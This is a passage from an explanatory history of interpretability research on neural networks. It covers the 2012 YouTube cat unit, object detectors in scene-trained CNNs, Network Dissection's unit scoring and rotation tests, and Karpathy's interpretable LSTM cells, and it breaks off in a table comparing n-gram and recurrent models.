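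The untrained network scored 67.0%, so training without face images still gained 5.5 percentage points, compared with 14.7 in the original training. Features learned from other objects may help to distinguish faces from random photographs. The OpenCV detector also presumably missed some faces, leaving them in the training data. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with cats removed.

None of this shows that the network used the units. The best ones were in the highest layer, so no later layer depended on them, and nobody ablated them. The top stage was trained only to help reconstruct the output of the stage below.

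The story spread despite these gaps. Dean told Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat", and the article included the cat image the network had produced. Ng was more careful about the biology and called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful".

### The ImageNet result

The same paper included a second result that is easy to confuse with the cat unit. Le and colleagues also tested whether features learned without labels could improve a network later trained with labels. They first trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube and ImageNet, a step called unsupervised pretraining. Then they added a classifier for each ImageNet category on top and trained the whole network, including the lower layers, on labelled ImageNet images. The labelled training was a larger job than the original experiment and took 2,000 machines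 a week, according to the conference version of the paper.

The network put 15.8% of test images into the correct category out of about 22,000 (20,000 in the conference version). Random guessing would get less than 0.005% right, and the best earlier result was 9.3%. The researchers advertised the gain over that result as a 70% relative improvement, which Dean and Ng attributed to "taking advantage of the vast amounts of unlabeled data available on the web".

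As a control, the researchers trained the same network from random weights on the labelled images alone, and it reached 13.6% accuracy. So 4.3 points of the 6.5-point improvement over the earlier record came without any learning from unlabelled images. Pretraining added the other 2.2 points, about a third of the improvement.

Unlabelled pretraining mattered more on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. The network scored 16.1% without it, below the earlier record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with it. Pretraining added 2 to 3 points on both versions, but it was not the main cause of the advance on the version that made the headlines. Neither result is evidence about the cat unit in particular, because the labelled training could change every weight in the network and the classifiers used all the top-layer units together.

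### Cheaper replications

Few laboratories had a thousand machines to spare, but Coates, Karpathy and Ng found face-selective units with only 30 machines and 240 cores. They reported this in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, published later in 2012. Three years after that, Andrej Karpathy described the quotation-mark unit.

Their method was much simpler than an autoencoder. It used K-means clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and represents each group by one template. The researchers first learned 6,400 small templates, mostly edges, spots and curves, from 8-by-8-pixel patches. They pooled similar templates, so that a slightly shifted edge would still produce a response, and then clustered the pooled responses to whole 32-by-32-pixel patches. This second clustering produced 150,000 larger templates, each of which acted as a unit.

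The training data were 57 million grey patches cut at random from the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos. The researchers cut the patches at random because people usually point the camera at their subject, so faces and cats may already have been well framed in the full frames that Google used. Most of the random patches showed clutter or parts of objects, and the researchers estimated that far fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained a well-framed face. A handful of units still became selective for faces.

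Coates, Karpathy and Ng also scored their units by a more demanding measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of every threshold and falls when false alarms make up more of the detections. The best unit scored 86%. A linear classifier they trained on the raw pixels of labelled faces scored 77%, and the best unit they obtained by clustering pixels directly, without the pooling step, scored 64%. A unit that developed without labels therefore beat a simple detector trained with them, though a linear classifier is about the weakest detector anyone would train for the purpose.

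Clustering favors local codes because it assigns each patch to a single template. If faces form a distinct group among the patches, some template is likely to represent them. A selective unit is therefore less surprising in a clustering system than in one that can spread a face over hundreds of units. The sparsity penalty in the Google network also favored local codes, but less strongly.

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) reported a closer replication in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They rebuilt the Google network almost exactly, with 1.8 billion weights and 10 million YouTube thumbnails, and ran it on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that are also very fast at neural network arithmetic. Three machines could train a network of this size in a couple of days. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the price of Google's equipment at around $1 million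 and the GPU system's at around $20,000.

The best units in this network scored 88.2% for faces, 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats, on test sets weighted so that always answering "no" scored 64.7%. The first two figures are higher than Google's and the third is slightly lower. The best unit in an untrained network scored 64.8%, barely above that baseline, which is further evidence that choosing the best unit on the test images raises the score only a little. Le helped the researchers reproduce the result, so the replication was not wholly independent, but it used different software and hardware and newly collected images.

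Coates and colleagues then trained a network six times larger, with 11.2 billion weights, on 16 machines. The best scores fell to 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for bodies and 69.4% for cats, which the researchers called surprising. The drop is evidence against the idea that the cat unit emerged because the Google network was so big. More tuning raised the scores slightly, and the researchers suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

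They did not establish why the scores fell. The larger network may just have been badly tuned. Or it may have represented cats as well as the smaller one did, but across several units, which a test of the single best unit would not detect.

### The turn to labels

By then the field was already moving away from unlabelled images, mainly because of AlexNet, the image-labelling network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it only on labelled photographs, with no unsupervised pretraining. It had 60 million weights, about a seventeenth as many as Google's network, and training took five to six days on two GPUs.

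AlexNet became known through that year's ImageNet competition, in which entries labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks and failed on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a version of the network on the 10,000-category collection that Google had used. It labelled 32.6% of the images correctly on the first guess, compared with 19.2% for Google's pretrained network. The two groups split the images into training and test halves differently, but this hardly affects the comparison when the gap is so large.

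So a much smaller network, which differed in several ways, did far better without unlabelled data. It was convolutional, so it needed far fewer weights. Its units turned negative totals into zero, which made training several times faster. The researchers enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They also randomly switched off half the units in two layers at each training step, a technique called dropout, to stop the network from memorising its examples. They still expected unsupervised pretraining to help, but wrote that they left it out to keep the experiments simple.

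*From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) offered an explanation for why training without labels was so slow to help training with labels. It argues that the two conflict, because most methods without labels are designed to keep as much information about the input as possible, while training with labels filters out whatever is irrelevant to the task. Given a picture of a cat on a sofa, an autoencoder has to reconstruct the sofa as accurately as the cat, but a network that only has to output "cat" can discard the information about the sofa.

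In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that unsupervised learning had been a catalyst for the revival of deep learning, but that the successes of supervised learning had since overshadowed it. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* quotes the remark and faults them for omitting earlier work on pretraining, but does not show that unsupervised learning was still held in high regard at the time.

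Learning from unlabelled images eventually recovered, using different training objectives. One method, DINO, trains a network to match the outputs of another version of itself. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a DINO network labelled up to 80.1% of ImageNet images correctly after researchers trained a single final layer with labels. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), reports state-of-the-art results on a wide range of visual tasks without further adjustment of the main network.

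For the next few years, however, researchers had most reason to look inside networks trained with labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues had begun to do this with AlexNet. Its first layer had learned to detect edges and coloured blobs. To examine the last hidden layer, they compared the activation patterns that different photographs produced across all 4,096 units. Photographs with similar patterns tended to show the same kind of object, such as dogs or elephants in various poses, even when their pixels had little in common. The researchers did not report what any single unit in that layer responded to.

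## Object detectors in networks trained to label images, 2013 to 2017

A hidden unit that responds to lamps is more surprising in a network trained only to name rooms than in one trained to name lamps. Nobody gives the room-naming network the label "lamp" or marks where the lamps are, so a lamp unit presumably develops because lamps help to tell bedrooms from kitchens.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for such units in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. The scene network was trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 place categories, and its first guess was correct for 50.0% of test images. The object network was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 object categories and was correct for 57.4% of the test images in its own task.

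They first checked whether the scene network's answers depended on objects. They took correctly labelled pictures in which people had outlined every object, and repeatedly deleted the object whose removal least lowered the score for the right scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore pictures. The network clearly relied on objects, but the test did not show whether single units represented them.

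### Asking people what a unit responds to

A convolutional network applies each unit at every position in a picture, so the unit's response is a grid of activations, called an activation map. Each activation depends on only part of the picture, called the unit's receptive field. For the last convolutional layer, after pooling, the architecture allows a receptive field 195 pixels across, large enough to contain a lamp, a bed and much of the wall.

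Zhou and colleagues measured how much of that area the units actually responded to. They ran about 200,000 photographs through the network and selected those that most activated a given unit. They then covered a small patch of each photograph, 11 by 11 pixels, and recorded how much the activation changed. Moving the patch three pixels at a time gave about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph and a map of the regions that affected the activation. They centred these maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In the scene network, the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer were about 72 pixels across, roughly a seventh of the possible area. This method helps with the problem of the bird on the branch, because covering the branch shows whether the response depends on it.

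The researchers then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the 60 images that activated each unit most, with the relevant region highlighted. The workers named what the images had in common, marked the ones that did not fit, and put the concept into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers included three images to which the unit responded very negatively, and workers had to reject these before submitting their answers.

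The researchers counted only units with a precision above 75%, meaning that more than 45 of the 60 images fitted the name. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Units in the early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while more of the units in later layers responded to objects and scenes.

Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, the paper lists 115 as not detecting objects, which leaves 141 that did. In a later talk, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou gave figures of 151 for the scene network and 59 for the object network. On either count, the scene network had more than twice as many object detectors as the object network, even though it had never received an object label. This makes some sense, because scenes are made up of objects, while a dog is recognized by parts such as legs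 and muzzles. The object network did have more units that detected object parts.

The scene network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a different type of lamp. To explain why some objects got more units than others, Zhou and colleagues compared the number of units per object with two measures. It had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a collection of labelled scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue. An object's usefulness for the task therefore predicted its number of units better than its frequency did. Hinton's family-tree network had similarly learned to represent generation but not sex.

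The 75% criterion has two problems. As with the monarch unit, a unit can have high precision on its top 60 images but a very low hit rate. The workers also chose the name after seeing the images, which makes a good fit more likely. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the object units on 8,220 fully labelled photographs, and reported that many units located their objects very well. But they had no control to show how many "detectors" the same workers would have found in arbitrary mixtures of units.

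### Random directions look meaningful too

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already tried such mixtures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated the activations of a layer as a list a₁, a₂, … and chose a direction, which is a list of weights v₁, v₂, …, to get a single quantity:

response along v = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

A single unit corresponds to a direction in the space of activations in which that unit has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Szegedy and colleagues chose the weights at random instead and looked at the images with the highest responses. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. With photographs in AlexNet, the top images for random directions also seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. The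 researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that individual units have no special status in it.

(The paper is better known for its other finding, adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. A car classifier that the researchers trained on the top-layer features of Google's 2012 network failed in this way too.)

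The evidence about random directions was thin because the researchers judged the images by eye, showed only a few rows of them and calculated no score. Their result also has a fairly mundane explanation. Krizhevsky and colleagues had found that photographs of the same kind of object produce similar activation patterns in AlexNet's last hidden layer. If a picture of a flower produces the highest response along some direction, other flower pictures will produce nearly the same response, so almost any direction would have a coherent list of top images.

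If this is right, a coherent set of top images can't show that a unit is special, though the unit may still be. Settling the question required scoring units and random directions on a whole collection of images, using concepts chosen in advance.

### Scoring units against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) provided such a score in *Network Dissection*. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. People had outlined most of the objects and parts, so the labels specify which pixels belong to a lamp, for example.

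The method takes one unit at a time and needs no further training:

1. Run every image through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above that level.
3. Compare the marked region M with the region L that people labelled as a given concept, over all the relevant images.

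The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both M and L / pixels in either M or L

The researchers called a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04. If a unit qualified for several concepts, they kept the one with the highest score. They then counted the distinct concepts in each layer, so six lamp detectors would add only one to the total.

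A threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels in the whole collection and lamps also cover 1,000, the unit passes with an overlap of just 77 pixels, because 77 divided by the 1,923 pixels covered by either is about 0.04. Under 8% of the pixels the unit marks would then show lamps, and the unit would mark under 8% of all lamp pixels. The threshold is still far above chance. If the unit and the lamps each covered a random 0.5% of the collection, the expected score would be about 0.0025.

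The scores are low partly because a unit marks only about 0.5% of positions. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the score can't go much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. A modest score may therefore mean either high precision with a low hit rate or mediocre values of both. Some units scored much higher, such as a train unit with a score of 0.29 that Bau and colleagues found in ResNet, a newer network with over 100 layers. They also reported that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is more trustworthy for comparing networks than for deciding whether any one unit is a detector. Gale and colleagues later found that many of the units it labels as object detectors have poor hit rates or high false-alarm rates.

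Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human descriptions. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, counts the interpretable units in each layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The counts in the table are based on people's descriptions, which other raters confirmed.

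| Convolutional layer | Units | Interpretable | Colour or texture | Object | Part, material or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 30 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 40 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 45 |

The progression from colours and textures to objects matches the one LeCun and colleagues had described. The number of object units in the last row depends on the counting method. Zhou and colleagues' original criterion had given 141 for the same layer. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) reports that the automatic method found 81 in a similar scene network.

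### How the training task changes the units

Those 81 units covered 40 different objects. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet had 49 object units covering 21 objects, so the scene network was again ahead. In ResNet, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found more object units after training on objects than after training on scenes (858 against 774), but those units covered fewer objects (75 against 84). Broden's choice of concepts probably explains some of this. ImageNet has many categories of dog, but units for different breeds would all count as "dog" in Broden, so an object network would seem to detect fewer kinds of object than it does.

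Bau and colleagues also tested networks that had learned without human labels, from tasks such as colouring grey photographs or reassembling shuffled pictures. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since it received only grey pictures. According to MIT CSAIL's results pages, 99 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network with unusually long training matched concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04, covering 61 concepts. The totals were 48 units covering 21 concepts for a network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video, and 37 units covering 13 concepts for one that learned to estimate how a camera had moved. Concept-like units can evidently form without labels, but with the methods of 2017, training with labels produced more of them.

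The concept a unit detects can also change when the network is retrained for a different task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took the AlexNet trained on objects and continued its training on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept and 117 did not. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. For most of the units that changed, the old and new concepts looked similar in some way, usually in shape, texture or colour. Names like "dog detector" therefore need care, because the unit may respond to a white, shaggy appearance that dogs happened to have in the training pictures.

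### Rotating the axes

Scoring every unit allowed Bau and colleagues to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim. If most directions in a layer correspond to some nameable concept, replacing the units with random mixtures of them should change which concepts appear but leave their number about the same. If training instead aligns concepts with individual units, the number should fall.

They made the mixtures by rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer. Take two units, A for lamps and B for beds. A lamp gives activations of (1, 0) and a bed gives (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces two new quantities:

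r₁ = 0.71A + 0.71B

r₂ = −0.71A + 0.71B

A lamp now gives (0.71, −0.71) and a bed gives (0.71, 0.71), so the first quantity no longer separates lamps from beds. But no information has been lost, because 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂ gives back the original A.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

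Rotating the layer's activations did not change the network's accuracy, because the next layer could begin by undoing the rotation. In a more informative test, Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked whether new upper layers could learn from the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of a scene network with an accuracy of 50.3%, reset the upper ones and trained them again. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated layer was about as useful for classifying scenes, although far fewer of its axes matched a nameable concept.

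This is good evidence against the strong claim that individual units are no more meaningful than random directions, at least in the layers tested. It also helps explain why the claim had seemed right. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated axis still looked very consistent, but the axis scored lower than the best single unit across the whole collection. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at top images, where the difference is hard to see.

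It is less clear why training favours the units' own axes. A plausible reason is that AlexNet sets negative totals to zero separately for each unit, so the axes matter to the calculation in a way that arbitrary directions do not. Bau and colleagues did not test this, but they found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

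The two groups may also have been examining different parts of the network. Szegedy and colleagues made their claim about the last layer of features, while the rotation experiment used the last convolutional layer, which has hidden layers above it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that hidden units in those upper layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. In one case, activation maximisation kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Units in those layers might therefore be no more interpretable than random directions.

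A unit can match a concept better than a random direction does without being the best match for it. A carefully chosen combination of units might match lamps better than any lamp unit does, and the rotation experiment did not include a search for one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes how researchers came to prefer such combinations, or directions, because many units respond to several unrelated things. According to the later idea of superposition, units do this because networks store more features than they have units.

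On the project's website, Bau and colleagues called their observations of interpretable units "just a hint". They measured how well units match concepts but did not switch any units off. New upper layers learned almost equally well from the rotated activations, so a network can evidently name scenes without a separate unit for lamps. Ablating the lamp units would test whether the original network relied on them.

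## Karpathy's character-level networks and their interpretable cells, 2015

Units are often easier to interpret in text than in images. A unit that responds to pictures of lamps might be responding to the shade, the bulb or the bedside table, but a short program can work out whether each character in a novel is inside quotation marks. In May 2015, Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* described networks that had learned only to predict the next character of a text, yet had units that tracked this property and several like it. Karpathy, Johnson and Li then examined such networks more systematically in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015).

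### Predicting the next character

The task is the one Elman had set in 1990 with a stream of letters. The network receives one character at a time, updates a running state and outputs a score for every character in its alphabet. A formula called the softmax turns the scores s into probabilities:

probability of character k = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Karpathy illustrated this with an alphabet of four letters and the single training word "hello". After the letter "h", an untrained network might give scores of 1.0 to "h", 2.2 to "e", −3.0 to "l" and 4.1 to "o". The softmax converts these to about 4%, 12.5%, less than 0.1% and 84%. The correct next letter is "e", so the error is −ln(0.125), or about 2.08.

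"Hello" also shows why the network needs a running state. After the first "l" the next letter is another "l", and after the second it is "o". The input is the same both times, so the network can only tell the two cases apart by using information it has kept about the earlier letters.

To generate text with the same network, a program picks a character at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats.

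### The LSTM, gate by gate

A plain recurrent network calculates its state h from the current input x and its own previous state:

h = tanh(W₁x + W₂h_previous + b)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With each new character, the network recombines the values in its whole state, so information about an opening bracket has to persist through every update.

Training has a similar problem. Thomas (2025) explains in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that we can picture the network as a very deep one with a copy of its layers for each character. Back-propagation has to carry the gradient back through all the copies. If each step shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, only 0.003% is left after 100 characters, and training can hardly connect a closing bracket with an opening one that far back.

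The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces both problems. Each of its units has a memory cell that holds a stored value c, separate from the output h. At every step the network calculates four numbers for each cell:

f = σ(w_f·v + b_f), the forget gate

i = σ(w_i·v + b_i), the input gate

o = σ(w_o·v + b_o), the output gate

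g = tanh(w_g·v + b_g), the candidate value

Here v is a list of the current inputs and the previous outputs of all the cells in the layer. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), gives a number between 0 and 1, so each gate can be shut, open or somewhere in between. The cell then updates its stored value and its output:

c = f × c_previous + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

The forget gate (f) sets how much of the old value stays. Despite the name, 1 means "keep everything" and 0 means "erase". The input gate (i) sets how much of the candidate value (g) enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives. If a cell holds 0.8, then with f = 1 and i = 0 it still holds 0.8 after the next character, whatever that character is. With f = 0, i = 1 and g = −0.5, it holds −0.5.

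Because the update adds the new material to the old value, only the forget gate shrinks the gradient as it passes back along the stored value. When the forget gate's value f is 0.999, about 90% of the gradient remains after 100 characters. In networks with several layers, each layer works the same way, but those above the first take the outputs of the layer below as their inputs.

### Brackets before 2015

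Two earlier groups had found that recurrent networks could close brackets they had opened. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 1,500 hidden units for five days on eight GPUs. The current character helped determine the network's weights between one state and the next. The generated text balanced parentheses and quotation marks over around 30 characters. To do this, a model that relies on counting which character follows each string would need counts for 31-character strings, and most strings that long never occur twice.

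They also prompted a network trained on machine-learning papers with "(ABC et al" and "ABC et al". No author called ABC appeared in its training text. The network continued the first in the style "(ABC et al., 2003)" and the second in the style "ABC et al. (2003b)". *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) notes that this network design later fell short of LSTMs on character-level prediction.

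In 2013 Hermans and Schrauwen trained plain five-layer recurrent networks on Wikipedia text for *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. They tracked the score for a closing parenthesis as one network read a 296-character phrase in parentheses. The top layer's contribution to the score rose at the opening parenthesis, stayed high throughout the phrase and dropped right after the closing parenthesis. The training sequences had been only 250 characters long, so the network could not have learned this from phrases that long. Hermans and Schrauwen concluded that it had learned a nearly stable state that persists until something ends it.

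When a full stop ended a sentence inside parentheses, the network's probability of closing them collapsed, but the full stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." had no such effect. The network also did not respond to a parenthesis that began a sentence, and it could not handle nested parentheses. "Inside parentheses" therefore only approximately describes what the state represented.

Hermans and Schrauwen also removed each layer's direct contribution to the output. Without the bottom layer's contribution, the generated text turned into strings of rare symbols. Without the top layer's, it became word-length strings of plausible syllables. This form of ablation acted on whole layers, so it did not show whether any single unit kept track of the parentheses.

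### What the samples got right and wrong

Karpathy's post made character-level networks famous, mainly through the text they generated. He trained two- or three-layer LSTMs on several kinds of text and published samples along with the code.

| Training text | Size | What the samples got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's works | 4.4 MB | Speakers' names, layout of a play, verse-like lines | Little sense from one line to the next |
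| Wikipedia, with its markup | 96 MB | Links, headings and lists, with nested tags closed in the right order | Invented web addresses and dates |
| A textbook on algebraic geometry, in the typesetting language LaTeX | 16 MB | Formulas and theorems that almost compiled | Opened a "proof" and closed a "lemma", left a list unclosed |
| Source code of Linux, an operating system | 474 MB | Indentation, brackets, strings, comments | Used undefined variables, returned values from functions declared to return none |

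The mock Shakespeare is the weakest evidence of long memory, because a program that only counts which characters follow each short string can also write passable Shakespeare. Brackets, tags and indentation are harder for such a program to get right, because the opening and closing symbols may be far apart with almost anything in between.

The failures were also alike in that the network seemed to lose track of names it had used earlier. In the LaTeX sample, it closed an environment with valid syntax but named the wrong kind. Karpathy thought that by the end of the proof it had lost the information about whether it had begun a proof or a lemma. Similarly, the generated code declared variables and then used different ones. Tracking whether a bracket is open takes a single true-or-false value, but tracking names takes much more information because there are so many possible names. These mistakes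 became rarer in larger and better networks.

### The cells

Karpathy examined the networks by running text through them and colouring each character according to one unit's activation. In the Wikipedia network, one unit was active only inside web addresses. Another was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link. It came on only after the second opening bracket, so some other part of the network presumably tracked whether the first had appeared. A third changed steadily from the beginning of a link to its end. A fourth switched off sharply after the first "w" of "www", which may have helped the network determine how many more to write.

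Karpathy and colleagues used two texts. *War and Peace*, with 3,258,246 characters, is almost entirely ordinary English. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, came to 6,206,996 characters and is full of formal structure. In the best LSTMs for each text they found cells whose stored values seemed to follow these properties:

- position in the line, starting high and declining with every character until the next line break
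- being inside quotation marks
- being inside the condition of an "if" statement, the parentheses that hold the test a program has to make
- being inside a comment or a string, which are stretches of code that the computer does not execute as instructions
- depth of indentation, with higher values for more deeply nested code

The first of these shows that a cell's value can change gradually as well as switch on and off. For instance, a forget gate fixed at 0.97, with nothing new entering the cell, would reduce a stored value to about 12% of its original size over a 70-character line. The rest of the network could then read the position in the line from the remaining value.

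Karpathy reported that about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting that he could interpret, which would be about 77 of the 1,536 cells in a network with three layers of 512. He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network's state was "largely distributed". The other 95% may still have carried information, since colouring the text by one cell at a time would not reveal patterns spread across many cells.

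### A quotation cell worked by hand

Karpathy and colleagues observed that it is easy to write down weights that would let a cell track quotation marks. The open question was whether training would find anything like them. The following cell, with invented weights, shows how one could work. Let q be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let h be the cell's own previous output:

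f = σ(10 − 20q)

i = σ(−10 + 20q)

o = σ(10)

g = tanh(−5h)

On an ordinary character, the forget gate is σ(10), or about 0.99995, and the input gate is σ(−10), or about 0.00005, so the cell keeps its value and adds almost nothing to it. At a quotation mark the two gates swap values, so the cell replaces its value with the candidate. The candidate has the opposite sign to the previous output, so the stored sign flips.

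Suppose the cell starts at −1, which stands for "outside a quotation". The output gate is almost fully open, so h is about tanh(−1), or −0.76.

| Moment | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Stored value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening mark | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| First ordinary character | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.999 | 0.999 |
| 230th ordinary character | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.999 | 0.98 |
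| Closing mark | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | −0.999 | −0.999 |

Over 230 characters, a stored 1 falls only to about 0.98, and the loss has two equal causes. Multiplying by 0.99995 that many times removes about 1%, and the nearly shut input gate lets in a small value of the opposite sign, which removes another 1%. The closing mark then resets the cell to almost full strength. Even after 2,300 characters, the value would be about 0.8.

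Karpathy and colleagues carried the error back through only 100 characters during training, so no training step could directly link a closing quotation mark to an opening one more than 100 characters earlier. Yet one of their cells tracked a quotation of about 230 characters. They hypothesized that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones.

The invented cell shows why this is plausible. The network applies the same weights at every character, and the four formulas include no count of the characters read so far. If training on quotations of 30 or 80 characters produces the rule "keep the value until the next quotation mark", the rule works just as well at the 101st character and the 230th. Hermans and Schrauwen's network had likewise kept track of open parentheses for longer than the length of its training sequences.

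But the rule depends on the gate being almost fully open. With a forget gate of 0.99, only 10% of the stored value would remain after 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate in their networks was above 0.9, and found several cells whose forget gates almost always exceeded that value. They called these cells nearly perfect integrators, meaning that they add up new material without losing the old. A threshold of 0.9, however, is lenient. A gate fixed at 0.9 would keep only 35% of a value after ten characters and practically none after 230, so we can't tell from this measurement how long the cells could hold a value.

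The calculation shows only that an LSTM can track quotations this way. The trained cell may have worked differently, which could be tested with speeches of several paragraphs. English convention repeats the opening mark at each new paragraph without closing the previous one. The invented cell would flip to "outside" at the second paragraph, while a cell that also used the line break before the mark could stay on "inside".

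### Cells found by eye

Karpathy found the cells by looking through coloured text and choosing the ones that looked interesting. The paper shows passages in which the cells behave as described, but gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates. Quotations would have been easier to score than most concepts. A short program could have labelled all 3.3 million characters of *War and Peace* as inside or outside a quotation. Applying a threshold to the cell's value and comparing the results with those labels would have given every measure in the worked example with 100 cats.

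Without those numbers, it is hard to know how selective the quotation cell was. It might have failed at a full stop inside a quotation, as Hermans and Schrauwen's parenthesis state did. But a cell is unlikely to switch at both ends of a 230-character quotation by chance, and quotation marks leave less room than sixty photographs for researchers to name a unit after the concept they hoped to find.

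Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found that such cells also appear in other networks, but that they are unusual. Their tool, *LSTMVis*, finds patterns in an LSTM's state. The user highlights a stretch of text, and the tool picks out the units that stay above a chosen threshold throughout it. It then searches the rest of the text for other places where the same units are active together. The user can therefore start from a phrase and look for a group of units, instead of inspecting units one by one.

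They first tried it on an artificial language of digits and nested parentheses, in which each digit had to match the current nesting depth. When they selected a passage at the fourth level, several units were active there, and the matching passages elsewhere were also at the fourth level.

In real text, groups of units were more informative than single ones. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word of newspaper articles. Selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned almost only other noun phrases, although they began with different words. In a follow-up analysis of every multi-word phrase in a labelled collection, the units' on-off patterns separated noun phrases from verb phrases, even though the network had never received either label. Single units with a clear meaning were rare in their text and biological data, and the exceptions they listed were units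 for quotation marks, brackets and commas.

Interpretable cells were more common in networks trained on music. In a network that predicted the next chord of rock and pop songs, some units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues attributed this to the more regular long-term structure of the chords. A quotation is regular in a similar way, since it has a definite start and end and affects later predictions throughout. That may be why single cells track quotations, while properties with less clear boundaries are spread over many cells.

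Strobelt and colleagues warned that their tool can help users form a hypothesis about the units but cannot confirm it. The same is true of coloured text. Thomas, who rebuilt Karpathy's network in 2025, admired how Karpathy had identified the neurons and added "good luck doing that with an LLM". However, researchers have traced how a much larger modern language model keeps track of its position in a line.

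### How far back the predictions reached

Karpathy and colleagues measured how well the networks as a whole used distant information, mainly by comparing them with n-gram models. These models predict the next character from counts of what followed the last n characters in the training text, and rely on shorter strings when a long one is rare. An n-gram model with n = 20 cannot use anything more than 20 characters back.

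Karpathy and his colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), each with one to three layers. The table gives the average error per character on text not used in training.

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 preceding characters | 1.194 | 0.982 |
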